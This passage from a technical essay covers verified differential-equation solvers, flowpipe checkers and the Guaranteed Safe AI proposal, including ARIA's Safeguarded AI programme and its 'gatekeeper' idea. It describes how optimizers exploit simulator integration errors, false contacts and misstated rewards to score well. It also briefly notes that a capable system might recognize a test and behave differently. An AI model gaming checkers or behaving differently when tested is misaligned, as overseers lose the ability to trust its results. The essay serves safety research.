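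Immler used the solver to check Tucker's computations for the Lorenz attractor. He condensed the output of Tucker's program into 400 rectangles, loosened some of the bounds slightly, and used the solver to confirm each rectangle's return region and the stretching of directions. This took 132 hours of processor time across 22 cores, while Tucker's own program took 30 hours on another machine. Verification therefore made the computation at most a few times slower, though the two programs use different algorithms.

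Immler's formal proofs required far more work than Tucker's solver. The solver has 3,800 lines of C++ and relies on an interval library of about 8,900 lines. The proofs are between 43,500 and 48,000 lines long, although less than a tenth of this is specific to the Lorenz equations. Anyone who changes a verified solver also has to repair its proofs, whereas a certificate checker still works when the solver changes.

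The formal proof does not yet cover all of Tucker's theorem. Immler assumes Tucker's hand-derived bounds near the origin and leaves the final step, from the numerical bounds to the existence of a chaotic attractor, for future work. The computation also depends on Isabelle's unverified translation of the solver into Standard ML and on the Standard ML compiler.

Work on verified solvers has continued in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. In *Computing Solutions for Systems of Multivariate Ordinary Differential Equations in Rocq*, Thies (2026) formalizes a solver that computes the solution's Taylor coefficients one after another. He proves that the series converges and gives explicit bounds on the truncation error, so a user can make the error as small as desired. He also provides a faster version based on interval arithmetic and demonstrates it on several examples. An earlier project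 involving Thies aims to turn proofs about differential equations into programs that compute with exact real numbers and so avoid rounding errors.

Lean is catching up with older proof assistants. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) reports that Lean's mathematical library now matches Rocq and Isabelle in its treatment of Taylor series and higher derivatives.

### Small faults and large searches

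An error of one part in ten million rarely matters when an engineer checks a single design with a comfortable margin. It probably matters more when an optimizer searches for plans that a checker accepts, but Qian and Platzer tested only fixed problems, without a planner.

Suppose a planner wants the largest starting value for x' = x² at which the checker accepts that x stays below a limit. The search raises the starting value until the computed upper bound reaches the limit. If that bound is too low by 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, the chosen plan exceeds the limit by the same amount.

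Searching over many plans also makes rare faults more likely to matter. If a checker wrongly accepts one unsafe plan in a million, a handful of test cases will almost certainly miss the fault. A search that tries ten million unsafe plans will find about ten that pass, and it will keep them if they score well.

Rounding errors have already caused similar failures in neural-network verifiers. Researchers have constructed networks and inputs for which a verifier certified a network as robust when it was not. They searched for these cases deliberately, but an optimizer could find such cases just by maximizing its score if unsafe plans tend to score higher.

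A planner can guard against small errors by keeping a clearance from the forbidden states. A clearance of 10⁻⁵ would have covered both gaps that Qian and Platzer found. A clearance offers less protection if the program never checked the remainder, because the error can then be any size, or if the system magnifies small errors, as the Lorenz system does.

Certificates also protect against larger errors. Checking one can take minutes, which is too slow for every candidate in a large search, but the planner needs a certificate only for the plan it will carry out. It can search with a fast tool, submit the best plan to the checker, and try the next best if the checker rejects it.

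## Do enclosures close off discretization exploits?

Optimizers have found much larger errors in ordinary simulators than the tiny gaps that Qian and Platzer found in Flow* and JuliaReach. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes two cases that depended on the time step.

In 1994, Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator advanced time with Euler steps, which worked well for ordinary swimming. But the search produced creatures that twitched small body parts so fast that integration errors accumulated. These errors added energy that the equations did not provide, so the creatures moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

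Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, so changing a robot's design could also change the time step. The search then favoured robots with only a few cells, because during a long step their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed the cells back out added energy, and the robots vibrated their way across the ground.

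Developers of simulated tasks now expect such exploits. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) write in *dm_control* that time discretization causes most of the instability in simulated physics, and that agents are "very good at discovering and exploiting instabilities". They therefore trained several kinds of agent on every task in DeepMind's Control Suite and revised the tasks until the physics seemed stable and impossible to exploit. Those agents found no exploit in the revised tasks, but a stronger optimizer still might. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can favour policies that use overlapping bodies, spurious impulses or contacts that wrongly stick, and that the time step helps determine which of these an optimizer can find.

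Simulator errors can also turn a success into a recorded failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes a robot controller that placed a can in a basket. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single step, the can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The physics engine, PhysX, had reported an overlap where the can and the basket did not touch. In a typical case, it removed a false overlap of 21.5 millimetres in one step of 4 milliseconds, which required a speed of 5.4 metres per second. Such false contacts also occurred in 19 successful episodes, since an ejected can may land back in the basket. No optimizer was searching for these ejections, but one that trained in this simulator might learn to use them.

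Sims and Cheney's team each patched their simulators after the exploits appeared, while Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded episodes with one setting changed. None of them describes anyone using validated integration to catch an exploit, so the case for enclosures rests on a proof rather than a demonstration. In practice, the number of state variables would be an obstacle. DeepMind's six-link swimmer has 16, one more than the largest nonlinear system in the 2026 competition, and DeepMind's simulated dog has 158.

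### Why an accepted plan cannot depend on the time step

Let U be the set of forbidden states. A checker accepts a plan only if it has computed enclosures F₁, …, Fₙ that together cover the time from 0 to T, and none of them touches U.

If a plan is unsafe, some true solution x is in U at some time t. That time falls within some step i, so x(t) lies in both Fᵢ and U. The checker accepts a plan only if no Fᵢ intersects U, so every plan it accepts is safe under the stated equations.

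The conclusion holds for any choice of time steps. A different step length can change whether the checker finds a proof, but it cannot make an unsafe plan pass. The argument relies on these premises:

1. Each enclosure contains every true solution throughout its step, even after rounding.
2. The enclosures cover every permitted starting state and disturbance, and every solution lasts until T.
3. U contains every state that the user wants to avoid.
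4. The checker accepts a plan only when the proof is complete.
5. The equations, including those of the controller, describe the machine that will carry out the plan.

The last premise matters only for conclusions about a real machine. A bug like the ones in Flow* and JuliaReach makes the first premise false, and a model with no solution after some contact makes the second false.

### A simulator that reports growth as decay

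Suppose an optimizer chooses the number k in x' = kx to make a state that starts at 1 shrink as fast as possible. An implicit Euler step of length h replaces x by x/(1 − hk). With h = 0.1 and k = 30, each step multiplies the state by −0.5, so after ten steps the simulated state is about a thousandth of its original size. The true state grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, during each step and reaches about 10¹³ after ten steps. The simulated state also changes sign at every step, which no true solution does, but a score based only on the size of x does not reflect this.

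In the simulator, the state decays for every k above 20, and it decays faster as k increases. If k can range from −30 to 60, the best choice for the true system is −30, which shrinks the simulated state to a quarter at each step. But the simulator scores every k above 50 even better, although the true state grows fastest there.

With k = 30 and h = 0.1, the basic existence test needs a box whose upper end b satisfies 1 + 3b ≤ b. No positive b does, so the program cannot produce an enclosure. With h = 0.01, the condition becomes 1 + 0.3b ≤ b, and the box [1, 1.43] passes. Ten order-3 Taylor steps then show that the state at t = 0.1 lies between 20.03 and 20.33, so the growth is visible in the enclosure. The true value is 20.09.

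A plan can fail the test at h = 0.1 without being bad. The stable equation x' = −30x fails at that step length, so the program has to shorten the step or use a higher order before it can tell good plans from bad ones. With k = 30, an order-7 test passes even at h = 0.1 and places the final state between 19.8 and 34.3, which also shows the growth.

A user who treats "not proved" as a pass loses the protection. At h = 0.1 the basic test fails for every k above 10, so a checker that accepted failures would accept every k above 20, where the simulator reports false decay. The test failures and the false decay coincide because both arise when the step is too long for how fast the system changes. In a larger system, an optimizer could also get plans through such a checker by adding contacts or chaotic motion until the program ran out of time.

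### Where to use the enclosure

Using the enclosure as the final acceptance test fully guarantees safety, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is accurate. If the score still comes from an ordinary simulator, the optimizer can choose a safe plan whose score is inflated by integration errors. To prevent this, the program can score each plan by the lowest value that any trajectory in the flowpipe could earn, which never exceeds the true score. A final test also doesn't improve the search. With whole-number values of k from −30 to 60, the simulator would rank ten growing systems above k = −30, and the checker would have to reject all ten. The search may also drift towards plans that are easy to enclose, which would lower performance but not safety.

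Enclosures can also guide training. Shen and Chou use them to avoid repeatedly training a controller and failing to certify it. Their formal planning problem requires every reachable set to be safe, but their planner only penalizes violations in the score. If a shortcut earns 5 points and its overlap with an obstacle carries a penalty of 2, the optimizer will take the shortcut. The trained system therefore still needs an acceptance test in continuous time.

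A run-time filter checks each action just before the machine takes it. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The planner's next action is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. If the car did so and then braked, it would need 27.8 metres in all. With an obstacle 27 metres ahead, the filter blocks the action and the car brakes at once. If the filter allows an action only when braking afterwards is provably safe, the car can always brake safely, even when the next proof fails or arrives late.

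The filter's guarantee depends on accurate limits for the sensors and brakes, and on starting from a state where braking is safe. An optimizer rewarded for speed will use all the margin the filter allows, so an error in the braking limit will affect many of its decisions, whereas a cautious driver might never reach that limit.

The last option keeps the existing simulator and adds a proved bound on its error. The earlier oscillator starts at x = 1 and must not fall below −0.9. Implicit Euler with h = 0.1 reaches only about −0.86, so the plan appears safe. To bound the error, the program joins the simulated points with straight lines and compares the slope of this path at each point with the slope the equation gives there. The mismatch can add at most ½h² = 0.005 of error per step. Because the oscillator does not magnify errors, the total after half a swing is at most 0.16. The true x could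 be as low as −1.02, so the plan no longer passes.

If the simulator's error is bounded separately for each plan, the optimizer cannot benefit from that error. A single margin based on typical plans is weaker, because the optimizer may find plans with larger errors. For unstable systems, the bound quickly grows too large for the simulation to prove anything.

### When the proof is about the wrong thing

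An optimizer can exploit errors in the equations just as it exploits errors in the time step. Suppose the model is x' = −kx, where k is the strength of a controller that reacts instantly. A larger k always makes x shrink faster in this model, so the optimizer raises k, and a flowpipe correctly confirms the faster decay. But if the real controller reacts 0.05 seconds late, the machine follows x'(t) = −k·x(t − 0.05). For k above about 31, this equation produces oscillations that grow without limit, which even exact integration of the simpler equation would not reveal.

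A model that predicts well on average can still fail in this way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observation, planning, execution and later updates.

Contact laws are a particularly uncertain part of many physical models. Zhou and colleagues placed the same can at 300 positions in its basket, without a robot. PhysX ejected the can in 91% of the trials, and MuJoCo with its default settings ejected it in 5%. PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart within one step, whereas MuJoCo separates them over several. When Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed in PhysX to 0.1 metres per second, the can stayed in the basket every time. An enclosure could accurately track the can's motion under any of these contact rules, but it could not show which rule describes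 a real can.

The false contacts came instead from a fixed threshold in the collision routine, which made PhysX mishandle the small triangles in thin walls. A validated integrator that used the same routine would accurately enclose the can's flight after a contact that never happened. To expose the error, the integrator would need an independent calculation of the distance between the can and the basket.

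The specification can also be wrong even when the simulated physics is right. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, the search produced tall, rigid ones that fell over. Krcah scored jumping by how far a creature's lowest block rose, and some creatures had a heavy head on a long pole and somersaulted so that the foot of the pole ended up high. Falling is real physics, so an enclosure would have confirmed both scores.

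*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a more precise way to state requirements. It can express conditions such as "stay below the limit from 0 to 5 seconds, and reach the goal within 10", but a precisely stated condition can still be the wrong one.

The machine may not run the system that the user verified. The 2026 traffic problem that Geretti and colleagues describe assumes that the car's position measurement is never off by more than 0.002 along either axis, or 2 millimetres if positions are in metres. The guarantee does not cover a car with worse sensors. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British programme on verified systems, that an organization receiving a proof from another needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question. A model can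 include some of these differences. For example, if compressing a neural network changes its output by at most 0.01, the program can treat the change as a disturbance of up to that size.

### Enlarging the model to fit the data

A user who does not know the exact equations can verify a whole family of them, using interval parameters for fixed unknowns such as mass and disturbance sets for changing influences such as wind. Larger ranges cover more possibilities, but they also widen the flowpipe and make a "not proved" result more likely.

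Measurements can help to set these ranges. A model is reachset conformant if its reachable sets contain every measured behaviour, after allowing for sensor error. If a measurement falls outside these sets, the user enlarges the ranges until the sets contain it. CORA includes tools for this, and Tang and Althoff used the method in their study of robot arms pressing on a surface.

For example, take x' = −x + w, where x starts at 1 and the disturbance w never exceeds W in size. After one time unit, the reachable values are 0.368 ± 0.632W. If the largest deviation from 0.368 in 99 accurately measured runs is 0.02, then W = 0.032 is just large enough to cover them all.

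The next run may still fall outside the fitted range. If all 100 runs, including the new one, come from the same random process, each is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the chance that the new run exceeds the range is 1 in 100. Reducing this to one in a million would take about a million runs. An optimizer also breaks the assumption of a single random process, because it chooses which behaviours to try and may choose ones that nobody measured.

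For the delayed controller with k = 1, starting from x = 1 with no earlier motion, adding a disturbance of at most 0.05 to the simple equation x' = −kx covers the whole effect of the delay. A user who tested only at k = 1 might conclude that the model needs very little enlargement. With k = 40, however, the real oscillations grow without limit, and no fixed disturbance bound can cover them for all time. Finite data can show that a model is too small, but proving that it is large enough requires further assumptions, such as a known limit on the delay.

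Measurements taken while the machine runs provide another check. Ammann recommends testing whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model. If a measured state lies outside the enclosure by more than the sensor error, at least one premise is false. The machine can then switch to a backup action, but the proof that the backup is safe may depend on the same faulty model.

### The debate over verified world models

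*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, proposes this combination of model, specification and proof as a general approach to AI safety. A verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets a safety specification in a world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. A flowpipe checker is a small example, with the differential equations as its world model and the forbidden states as its specification.

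The paper argues that tests alone give too little assurance, because relying on them assumes that future situations will resemble the tests. A capable system might recognize a test and behave differently, and people may change their behaviour once the system is in use. The paper also compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

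The paper ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model formally verified to be a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning that it allows everything the physics allows. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

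Enclosures are one step towards level 4, because a flowpipe, unlike an Euler map alone, is a sound abstraction of its differential equation. But level 4 also requires a proof that the equation covers everything the physical system can do, and no integrator provides that proof.

One of the objections the proposal's supporters acknowledge is that physics is unfinished, so no model can be certain. The paper argues that current theories are accurate wherever today's AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within that domain. This answers doubts about fundamental physics, but a robot model depends on many more assumptions, such as that the robot's parts do not bend and that its friction stays within a range.

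Another objection is the computation and effort required. The paper itself expects "immense computational complexity" in deriving models from basic physics, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls sound abstractions of physical laws challenging to construct. The proposed answer is to build large models from smaller verified ones, as scientists describe a fluid without following each atom. This is plausible for machines that divide into weakly connected parts, but less so for a walking robot, whose contacts connect all its joints.

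*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn predictive models that can be formally analyzed and whose error relative to the environment can be measured. That would reduce the work of writing models by hand. However, an error measured from samples is reliable only where the samples are representative, a limitation that also applies to reachset conformance.

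People are hard to model too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, and suggests allowing a range of actions instead of predicting one. This keeps the proof sound but can make it very conservative. A pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of 113 square metres after three seconds, and a car that must avoid the whole circle may have to stop.

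Another difficulty is that people must still trust a proof's specification and assumptions. Ammann accepts this and wants tools that help people audit both, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such tools would have helped with Krcah's jumping creatures, but they cannot show that an audit found everything. All these objections and replies come from people who support the research, so they test the proposal less than an exchange with opponents would.

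Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, but it has changed direction. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

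In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the programme no longer needed a team to develop specialized AI for this workflow, because AI had improved faster than he expected. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, writes that the programme moved the £18 million reserved for that work into tools for modelling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical machines, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The programme will focus its demonstrations on cybersecurity.

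The stated reasons do not include a failure of verified physical models. Dalrymple still expects proof checkers to resist exploitation better than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A flowpipe has the same advantage over a set of simulations. In cybersecurity, though, the verified program can be the program that runs, which removes much of the doubt about whether the model matches reality, so success there would be little evidence that anyone can build a trustworthy model of a robot's contacts.
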